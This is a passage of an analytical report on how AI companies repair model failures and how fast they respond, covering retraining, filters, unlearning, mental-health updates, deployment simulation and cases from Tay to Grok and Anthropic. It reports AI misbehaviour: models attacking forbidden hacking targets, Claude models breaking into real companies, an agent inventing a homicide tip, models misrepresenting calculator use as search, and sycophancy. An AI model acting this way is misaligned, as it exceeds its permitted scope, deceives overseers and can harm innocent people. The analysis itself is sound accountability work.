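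The case also shows why a complaint is poor training feedback by itself. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, but lowering the score of every friendly answer would have made it colder and might not have stopped it from mentioning goblins. Approval can mislead even more, as it did when users' ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter users. Someone who knows what a good answer looks like has to supply the correction, which takes time and money.

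### Four kinds of repair

| Repair | What changes | Does it generalise? | Does it last? | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Many weights at once | Often, but unpredictably | Later training can weaken it | Changes in unrelated behaviour |
| Updated output filter | A separate program | Mostly to similar cases | As long as the operator runs it | Blocked harmless requests |
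| Direct editing | A few selected weights | Poorly | Poorly, after many edits | Damage to other knowledge |
| Removal of knowledge | Weights that support a subject | Partly | Often reversible | Loss of related knowledge |

The main advantage of **further training** is that it can improve a model's answers to questions that weren't in the training set, though unwanted habits such as the goblins spread in the same way. It can also replace a cruder fix, sometimes with slightly worse results. OpenAI used to rely on extra-cautious prompts to stop coding agents from overwriting users' work. For GPT-5.6, it trained the model itself to be cautious so that agents could work more independently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test that planted users' changes in the agent's workspace, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for leaving them alone, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5.

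Output filters are much quicker to update. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues took one example of each of several jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). They had a language model write variations on each example, then trained filters on the variations. Their best filter cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack more than 240-fold, but that of unfamiliar variants only about 15-fold.

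By 2026 developers were using much stronger filters. OpenAI reports that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those on earlier models. Some monitor the model's internal signals and can stop an answer partway through. OpenAI concedes that the safeguards get in the way of legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Additions outside the weights can be less disruptive. OpenAI added short safety summaries that carry forward signs of self-harm in conversations where they build up slowly, and in internal tests users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries.

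**Direct editing** tries to change one fact without a training run. Part of each layer in a language model works roughly like a lookup table. A pattern of numbers k, representing a product's name for example, goes in, and a pattern v, representing what the model associates with that name, comes out. A method called ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, calculates a small change to the layer's weights W so that the same input gives a new output v*:

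(W + change) × k = v*

Model editing is designed to change one association while disturbing others as little as possible. Researchers first reported near-perfect results, but their tests fed the edited model the correct answer word by word while it answered. When Yang and colleagues made models answer unaided in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), the success rate was 38.5%, compared with the 96.8% reported before. After 1,000 successive edits, the methods failed badly. Editing is also poorly suited to correcting a habit such as flattery, which is unlikely to depend on any single association.

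**Removal of learned knowledge**, or unlearning, usually means further training with a reversed goal for one subject:

quantity to minimise = error on material to keep − λ × error on material to remove

Unlearning trains a model to fail on an unwanted subject, but the knowledge is often hidden instead of gone. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that also protect a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Storing the weights with less precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, raised that to 83%.

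Leaving dangerous material out of the training data from the start works better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models initially trained without text about biological weapons, which withstood 10,000 steps of later training on the subject. But fixing a released model this way means training a new one from scratch, and the models in the paper could still use dangerous information that somebody put in the prompt. For most failures in use, the practical choice is to add a filter now and do further training later.

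### OpenAI's October 2025 update

The most fully described repair of a serious harm is the GPT-5 Instant version that OpenAI released on 3 October 2025, after distressed users had come to harm. It dealt with psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, while others rated answers or analysed their faults. OpenAI put the results into detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, which it used both to train the model and to measure it.

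| | Psychosis or mania | Self-harm or suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired answers in live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers to hard cases, as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Compliant answers in automated tests, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

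0.15% of 800 million weekly users would be 1.2 million people. The groups overlap. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change a lot because such rare conversations are hard to count.

The update very probably improved the answers, since live traffic, clinicians' assessments and automated tests all showed gains. The size of the improvement is less certain. The 65% reduction in undesirable answers in live use was reported without an absolute rate. If 10% of answers in such conversations had been undesirable before the update, 3.5% would still be undesirable after it, which is a great many answers at this scale. The clinicians' figures can't confirm the 65% because they use an older model as the baseline.

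Clinicians also agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable. If half the answers were bad, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. The automated tests are more consistent, but they score a model on how well it follows guides that OpenAI wrote and trained it on. None of the figures measures what happened to the users.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports some losses in other areas. On about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% in the August version to 44% in the October version, and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. These losses are small beside the gains for people in crisis, and another change in the same update may have caused them.

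### Later models lost some of the gains

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, alongside self-harm. It later added simulated conversations in which another model plays a difficult user and adapts to the answers. The table shows what share of the model's replies in the self-harm conversations broke OpenAI's rules. The left half comes from the July system card and the right half from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August update. The two tests may differ, so figures are comparable only within each half.

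| Reasoning model | Unsafe replies | Default chat model | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9.6% | GPT-5.3 Instant | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.5% | GPT-5.5 Instant | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2% | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 14.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 9.9% |

In both series, a new model lost much of the improvement earlier models had made. The August model produced three times as many unsafe replies as the one it replaced. Scores on an older test, which grades only the last answer in a fixed conversation, barely changed (0.937 to 0.934), so OpenAI might have missed the decline without the simulated users.

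OpenAI released the model anyway, because it had seen no increase in bad answers in a trial with live users, and promised to investigate why the live and simulated results disagreed. Both results could be right, since the simulated users are deliberately harder to handle than most real ones. But live trials are weak evidence about rare conversations, and favourable live results had misled OpenAI before, with GPT-4o. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

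Outsiders have found similarly mixed results. In August 2026 Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, published a test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied anonymised information about real conversations, which made the simulations more realistic. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help.

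The campaign group Common Sense Media judged OpenAI's service for teenagers an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). Two months earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.987 on self-harm and 0.808 on eating disorders in OpenAI's own tests for under-18s. Evaluations can reach such different results when they use different questions and standards, which is a good reason to have more than one examiner.

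OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier mental health tests focused on emergencies and left a gap in coverage of everyday stress and difficult relationships. It presents a test developed with more than 80 licensed experts.

### Do tests built from real conversations predict failures?

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks test models on real conversations that earlier models handled badly. They show whether an old failure has come back, but their scores are a poor measure of performance in everyday use because staff chose the conversations for their difficulty.

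The other method, deployment simulation, starts from a random sample of recent conversations. OpenAI removes the last reply from each, has the unreleased model write a new one, and uses another model to grade it. After release, OpenAI grades live replies the same way and compares the result with the simulation's forecast.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In 13 cases, the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The difficult prompts predicted the direction of change in 7 of them, about as well as a coin toss, while simulation predicted it in 12. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000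 messages, the real rate might be 15.

Some forecasts were much worse. Since GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models had sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which the company calls calculator hacking. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. A developer relying on that forecast would have thought the fault was nearly fixed. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can reduce. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change, although they were more useful for the behaviours that did change.

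The July system card forecast no calculator hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol, which is encouraging but needs confirmation from live use. OpenAI had also changed its simulation software so much since GPT-5.5 that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for that model. Forecasts have little value for accountability if the developer changes the software used to test them before the results are in.

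A fall in failures after an update, even if measured correctly, may have nothing to do with the repair, because failure rates also drift while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, partly because staff were changing system prompts and other settings.

The sample leaves out business customers, programmers' use through the API, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data, so it would not include the shop's chatbot. The method also replaces only one reply, so it can't reproduce a conversation that gets worse over several weeks because of a new model's replies. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

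Models rarely recognise this method as a test, which makes it especially useful for checking repairs. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 99% of conventional tests. Outsiders can use the method too, but less accurately. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when public chats from 2023 and 2024 were used instead of recent private ones.

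### How many clean trials prove a repair?

Suppose the developer retrains the shop's model, asks it n questions and sees no failures. As with samples of stored conversations, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n if the true failure rate is p. For small p, it falls to 5% when pn reaches about 3, which gives a simple rule:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the developer can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure.

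A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same proof would take about 470,000 trials. If the grader recognises only half of all failures, the original requirement doubles to 600,000. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, so 300,000 rewordings of one question would not qualify.

Staged release makes it slower to confirm that a repair worked. At 1% of traffic, the service with 10 million conversations a day would need 30 days to collect the 3 million clean conversations needed to show a failure rate below one in a million. Full release would be much faster, but it would expose every user to the failure if the repair hadn't worked.

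Targeted testing can save most of this effort when the developer understands the cause. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about mixing cleaning products, and the fault never appears elsewhere. If the model answers 300 realistic questions on that topic without failing, that puts its failure rate on the topic below 1%, and its rate across all conversations below one in a million. Targeted testing loses this advantage if staff have misjudged the cause, because the fault could then continue in conversations they never tested.

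OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows how much the evidence for a fix depends on the choice of test. The company gave models extremely hard hacking problems and placed a tempting target outside the assigned one. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra's training had penalised cheating in other tasks but had not included copies of this test, so the effect of the training seems to have generalised. Six days after publishing the result, OpenAI amended the card to stress that a test without failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

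The card also includes a related test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated. It might behave better with real targets, but Claude models had also called their surroundings a simulation before they broke into real companies.

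## How fast have companies responded to failures that everyone could see?

Outsiders can't easily check how well a company's repair works, but they can often check how quickly it responded. This is easiest when the failure was public, because posts, news reports and regulators' letters have dates. Five well-known cases can be timed this way: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gemini images of people, and three failures of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users on his social network X.

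### How to time a response

The table below gives five dates for each case. The date of the first public evidence is a proxy for the date of detection, because companies rarely publish when their own staff first knew of a failure.

Only the company can say when an engineer changed a setting, but it has an interest in making its response look fast. Outside reports are more independent, but they show only when people noticed a change.

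Without a minimum standard, a one-line apology would count as an explanation. According to the AI Incident Database, a company's response should cover what happened, why it happened, and what the company has done or will do to remedy the harm and prevent a repeat.

In the table, C marks a date from the company and O a date from outsiders.

| Case | Start | First public evidence | First containment | Repair | Explanation |
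|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 23 March 2016 (C) | Within a day (O) | About 16 hours after launch (O) | None; Tay never returned | 25 March (C) |
| Gemini images of people | About 1 February 2024 (C) | Week of 19 February (O) | 22 February (O) | From late August (C) | 23 February (C) |
| Grok on South Africa | 14 May 2025, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time (C) | 14 May (O) | Within a few hours (O) | By 15 May (C) | 15 May (C) |
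| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025 (C) | 8 July (O) | 8 July, after about 16 hours (C) | By 12 July (C) | 12 July (C) |
| Grok's sexualised images | Late December 2025, exact day unknown (O) | By early January 2026 (O) | About 9 January, in part (O) | Unknown | Unknown |

For comparison, OpenAI's first partial fix for the sycophantic GPT-4o update came about three days after the release began.

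### Tay and Gemini: a pause is not a repair

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on a Wednesday (Microsoft, 2016; Vanian, 2016). Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and the company took it offline within a day. By Friday the head of research, Peter Lee, had published an apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

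Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, on 30 March, staff accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during a test, and it began posting about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Switching Tay off had contained the failure, but staff could still turn the same faulty system back on.

Google's case shows more clearly how a pause differs from a repair. In February 2024 its Gemini chatbot made historical pictures inaccurate by adding people of various ethnicities, and it sometimes refused to show white people. The pictures went viral in the week of 19 February, and Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people that Thursday, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

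The next day, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible for the feature, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature came back but set no date.

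This is a good explanation by the database's standard, though it omits when Google's staff first noticed the problem. The first cause was presumably present when the feature launched three weeks earlier, so Google took about 21 days to contain the fault, although it did so within days of the pictures going viral.

Google began restoring images of people in late August 2024, first for paying users and with a newer image model. That was about 30 weeks after the launch, ten times as long as it had taken to stop the bad pictures. In the meantime, nobody could use Gemini to draw a person. Google would look fairly quick if companies were compared by when the bad pictures stopped, but one of the slowest if they were compared by when the feature worked properly.

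### Two Grok failures in 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then discussed attacks on white farmers. The off-topic replies continued for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

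xAI published an explanation the following night. It said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that Wednesday morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that the change had bypassed xAI's review process and that the company had reversed it. That article appeared less than 43 hours after the change, which puts an outside limit on how long the explanation took.

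Containing this failure was almost the same job as fixing it, because the cause was a sentence in the prompt and not something in the weights. But the explanation left out who had made the change and why.

xAI promised three improvements. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub so that the public could review every change, according to IT-Online. Gonzales, writing for the technology site eWeek, lists the other two as a stricter review process and round-the-clock monitoring to catch anomalies early.

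Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages, some of them praising Hitler. xAI disabled the bot's replies that day and apologised on 12 July. It blamed a change to the software that feeds posts to the bot. xAI said the change had been live for about 16 hours and had made Grok echo the extremist views of users it was replying to. Outsiders can confirm the date from the posts, but only xAI could know when the change began.

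### Grok's sexualised images of real people

The third Grok failure lasted much longer. From late December 2025, X users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them or put them in a sexual pose, and Grok often did so in public. Some of these people were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. If the images appeared over about two weeks, each extra day meant roughly 1,600 more.

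X's first response was a warning from its safety account at the start of January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Punishing users is reasonable when a few people find an obscure way to misuse a tool, but it does very little when the tool makes the same misuse available to everybody.

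The first real restriction came around 9 January, when X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such images, but anyone willing to pay still could. A few days later, X announced measures to stop users from editing pictures of people into explicit images. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that by 15 January the British media regulator had called this a "welcome development" while continuing its investigation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also acknowledged the steps, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026).

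xAI therefore took at least two weeks from the start of the failure to impose the broader restriction. Neither measure required changing the model's weights, and it is unknown whether xAI later trained the behaviour out of the model.

### Did the restrictions work?

A group of US attorneys general wrote that xAI's "limited measures" appeared to have reduced the volume of nonconsensual, sexually explicit images, but they demanded assurances that the safeguards were effective and durable (D.C. Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*).

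Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article appeared in October but doesn't give the date of the test, so it doesn't show that the fault lasted until then.

In June, the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and one American politician on Grok's own website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. xAI removed the images WIRED had found, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

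WIRED's finding is about hosting images, which is a different problem from generating them. Some of the pictures could have predated the January restrictions, and a better filter on new requests would not remove them. Reuters tested what Grok would generate, so its result is better evidence about the filter.

A filter can greatly reduce the number of images that get through and still fail against a persistent user. If it stops nine attempts in ten and each attempt is independent, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one image (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Someone with a guide to the workarounds would presumably need fewer attempts. To judge the restrictions properly, outsiders would need the number of requests, the share that Grok refused and the share that it wrongly fulfilled, before and after each change.

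### What the regulators did

The authorities opened their cases quickly and have been slow to decide them.

| Authority | First formal step in 2026 | What it is examining | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | 12 January | Whether X protected people from illegal content | Open; narrowed on 14 October |
| Information Commissioner's Office, the UK privacy regulator | 3 February | How X and xAI used personal data, and their safeguards | Investigation opened |
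| European Commission | 26 January | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Undecided on 3 December |
| California attorney general | 14 January | xAI's role in producing the images | Continuing on 17 February |

**United Kingdom.** The regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. xAI had replied separately on 9 January (Ofcom, 2026). In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok from accounts that Ofcom controlled (Digital Policy Alert).

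Ofcom's October update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that Ofcom discovered accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then dropped that part of the case without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. The update gives no measurement of how well the restrictions on Grok's images worked.

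Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It must first issue a provisional notice, hear X's reply and reach a final decision. By 5 December the investigation had been open for 327 days, and Ofcom hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

The UK's Online Safety Act also leaves a large gap in what Ofcom can investigate. It covers images that users share with each other, but generally not an image that a chatbot makes for one person in private, so Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The same model could produce the same picture on X and in the standalone service, but only the one on X would clearly fall under the Act. From 6 February, however, a separate law made it a crime for a person to create such an image or ask for one.

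**European Union.** The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X had assessed Grok's risks, including in a specific report that may have been due before launch. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, for a service with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

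While that investigation continued, the EU wrote and brought into force a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are better than vigorous enforcement of existing ones. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the new ban.

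California was the fastest authority to make a demand. Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation on 14 January (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026) and sent xAI a cease and desist letter two days later (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The investigation was still under way a month later, and Bonta was also setting up a programme to hold AI companies accountable (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

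A class action followed on 23 January. The plaintiffs alleged that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia took the strongest action, temporarily blocking Grok in January.

The regulators' final decisions came too late to shorten the first two weeks. The threat of a decision may have helped, since X tightened its restrictions within days of Ofcom opening its case. But protests from users, politicians and the press peaked at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects. Later costs could still influence the company's next decision. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million as it prepared to go public.

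### Does a repeated failure mean a broken promise?

xAI had promised better controls in May 2025, and it had two more public failures within eight months. It is tempting to conclude that the promise was empty. But a company can break a promise in the plain sense of not doing what it said, or it can keep the promise and find that the measure doesn't cover the next fault.

xAI's promise to publish the prompts looks like the second kind. The company did put them on GitHub, and that made one sort of tampering easier to spot. In July, however, xAI traced the main fault to other software, which outsiders could not have found by reading the prompts. Stricter review of the prompts would also have been of limited use against the image failure, since letting users edit photographs of real people was a product decision and not one employee's unauthorised change.

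The monitoring promise is harder to defend. xAI had said it would watch for anomalies at all hours, whatever their cause. Offensive posts from its own account, on a network under the same owner, are among the easiest failures to monitor. Yet the July change was live for about 16 hours, compared with a few hours of strange replies in May, and the image failure went on in public for weeks. Either the monitoring was inadequate or the people who received the warnings did not act on them. The public record doesn't show which, but the second seems more likely for the images, because X's safety account was already responding to the problem at the start of January.

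Outsiders can check a promise only if it is specific. "We will publish every prompt change" is easy to check. "We will monitor around the clock" would be checkable if the company set a target, such as disabling the bot within an hour of confirmed hate speech, and published how long it took each time.

### How far the five cases go

Tay, Gemini and the two Grok failures of 2025 suggest that companies tend to contain a failure quickly when its outputs are public and anyone can reproduce them. In each case the company acted within days, and usually within hours, of the outputs attracting wide attention. Reproducibility probably helps because a company can't dismiss a result that thousands of people can repeat, and its engineers can check a fix by entering the same request.

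The sexualised images were just as public and just as easy to reproduce, but the response was slower and less complete. One difference is that the other companies had little reason to keep the behaviour, while xAI was promoting Grok as a less restricted product and X sold access to its image tools. Publicity also puts less pressure on a company that thinks it may benefit from the attention. Vergnolle argues that xAI left out safeguards for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. According to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites, French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, though nobody has proved this.

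Publicity isn't always necessary for a fast response either. X fixed its faulty age checks as soon as Ofcom pointed them out, although the checks had attracted far less attention than the images. Ofcom had identified a specific fault and had the power to fine the company.

The sample is also biased toward fast responses, because these cases became famous by attracting pressure. Suppose a company has 100 visible faults. It contains the 10 that reach the news in one day each and the other 90 in 60 days each. Anyone who studied only the famous ones would report an average of one day, when the true average is about 54. There is also some bias toward slow responses, since a fault that lasts for weeks produces more victims and articles than one fixed in ten minutes.

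For the same reason, the five cases can't be used to rank the companies. Three of them involve xAI, which may well have weaker safeguards than its competitors, but Grok also answers people on a public network where anyone can take a screenshot. When a chatbot gives similar answers in a private conversation, often only the person it is harming sees them.

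## How fast have companies responded to harms that were hard to see?

When a chatbot harms someone in a private conversation, the first outside evidence may be a death, and the public may hear of it only when the family sues. The dates then come from court papers and company statements, in which each side chooses what to include, and a claim in a complaint is only an allegation until a court tests it. AI agents can cause another kind of hidden harm when they act on a stranger's website and no one there realises the visitor is a machine.

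### Character.AI and the end of open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. Her complaint alleges that the company designed the app to keep children hooked, that its characters had sexual conversations with her son, and that the app alerted nobody when he wrote about suicide. *What Comes After Harm?*, by Xiao, Zou and colleagues, records the case as a negligence claim over a death that followed emotional attachment to a chatbot.

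When the lawsuit became public, the company said it had recently added a pop-up that directed users to a crisis line if they typed certain phrases about self-harm. It also promised a reminder after an hour of use and stricter limits on what minors could see. In December 2024, after families in Texas also sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. These measures did little to address the main complaint, since a child could still spend every evening with a character and grow attached to it.

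The company ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, 21 months after the death and 13 months after the lawsuit. Even this limited who could have those chats without fixing the characters, which could presumably still behave the same way with an 18-year-old. The restriction also works only if the company can tell who is a minor.

The courts never decided whether the chatbot caused the death. In May 2025 the trial judge let the claims about the app's design go ahead, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. Settling let the families avoid a long trial, but other parents lost the chance to learn what the company's staff had known and when.

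### ChatGPT and the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him for months, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content.

If that figure is correct, the company's software flagged the danger long before April, but no person acted on it. It is debatable whether a company has detected a failure that only its software has flagged. The distinction hardly matters to the family, because an alert doesn't speed up the response unless it reaches someone with the authority to act.

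On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. It introduced parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the lawsuit, and began releasing the retrained GPT-5 Instant four days after that. In its answer to the court in November, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that Raine had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms by getting around the safeguards, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The lawsuit's account and OpenAI's could both be largely true, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and give harmful advice in the next.

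The parental controls let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. They protect only teenagers whose families set them up, and they do not protect adults in the same situation. The retrained model reached everyone, so it was probably the more important step, although later models lost some of its gains.

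OpenAI's measures after five weeks differed from Character.AI's after 13 months, so the two delays can't be compared directly. Character.AI had also announced mild measures straight away, and its later ones went further than those of OpenAI, which still lets teenagers have open-ended conversations.

In both cases, the failure lasted longer than the time counted from the death. In an amended complaint, Raine's parents allege that OpenAI loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm in May 2024. If a court agreed that the failure began then, the first containment would have taken about 16 months instead of five and a half.

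### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking part in an automated test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings, and the model filled in the tip form.

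Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting a form.

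Anthropic detected the tip in late September, about ten weeks after it was sent. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published a report two days later. The police learned where the tip had come from 81 days after receiving it, and called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before detection, but Anthropic then took another week or two to tell the police, which is hard to justify when the only urgent task was to tell them to ignore one message.

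The tip did little damage because the police system marked it as spam and nobody passed it on to detectives. The police did not know that an AI was involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had minimal real-world impact and as much less severe than the earlier break-ins. That describes the outcome fairly, but the outcome depended on luck. If the system had let the tip through, the invented sighting could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

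Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This was possible because the failure happened in its own testing. Customers also use Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic could not switch off their agents' internet access without breaking their products.

The police had no reason to complain to Anthropic, because a false tip from an AI looks like one from a person. This makes agents' actions harder to detect than a chatbot's bad advice, since the person who gets the advice knows which chatbot gave it.

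### What prompted the searches

Break-ins by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for about as long. The earliest of the three it first disclosed happened in April 2026. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out that the review began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

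That criticism seems justified for the systems Anthropic had at the time. The fourth break-in, from January, also surfaced only through work for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The episode is a good argument for prompt disclosure, since one company's announcement led another to discover its own failure within three days.

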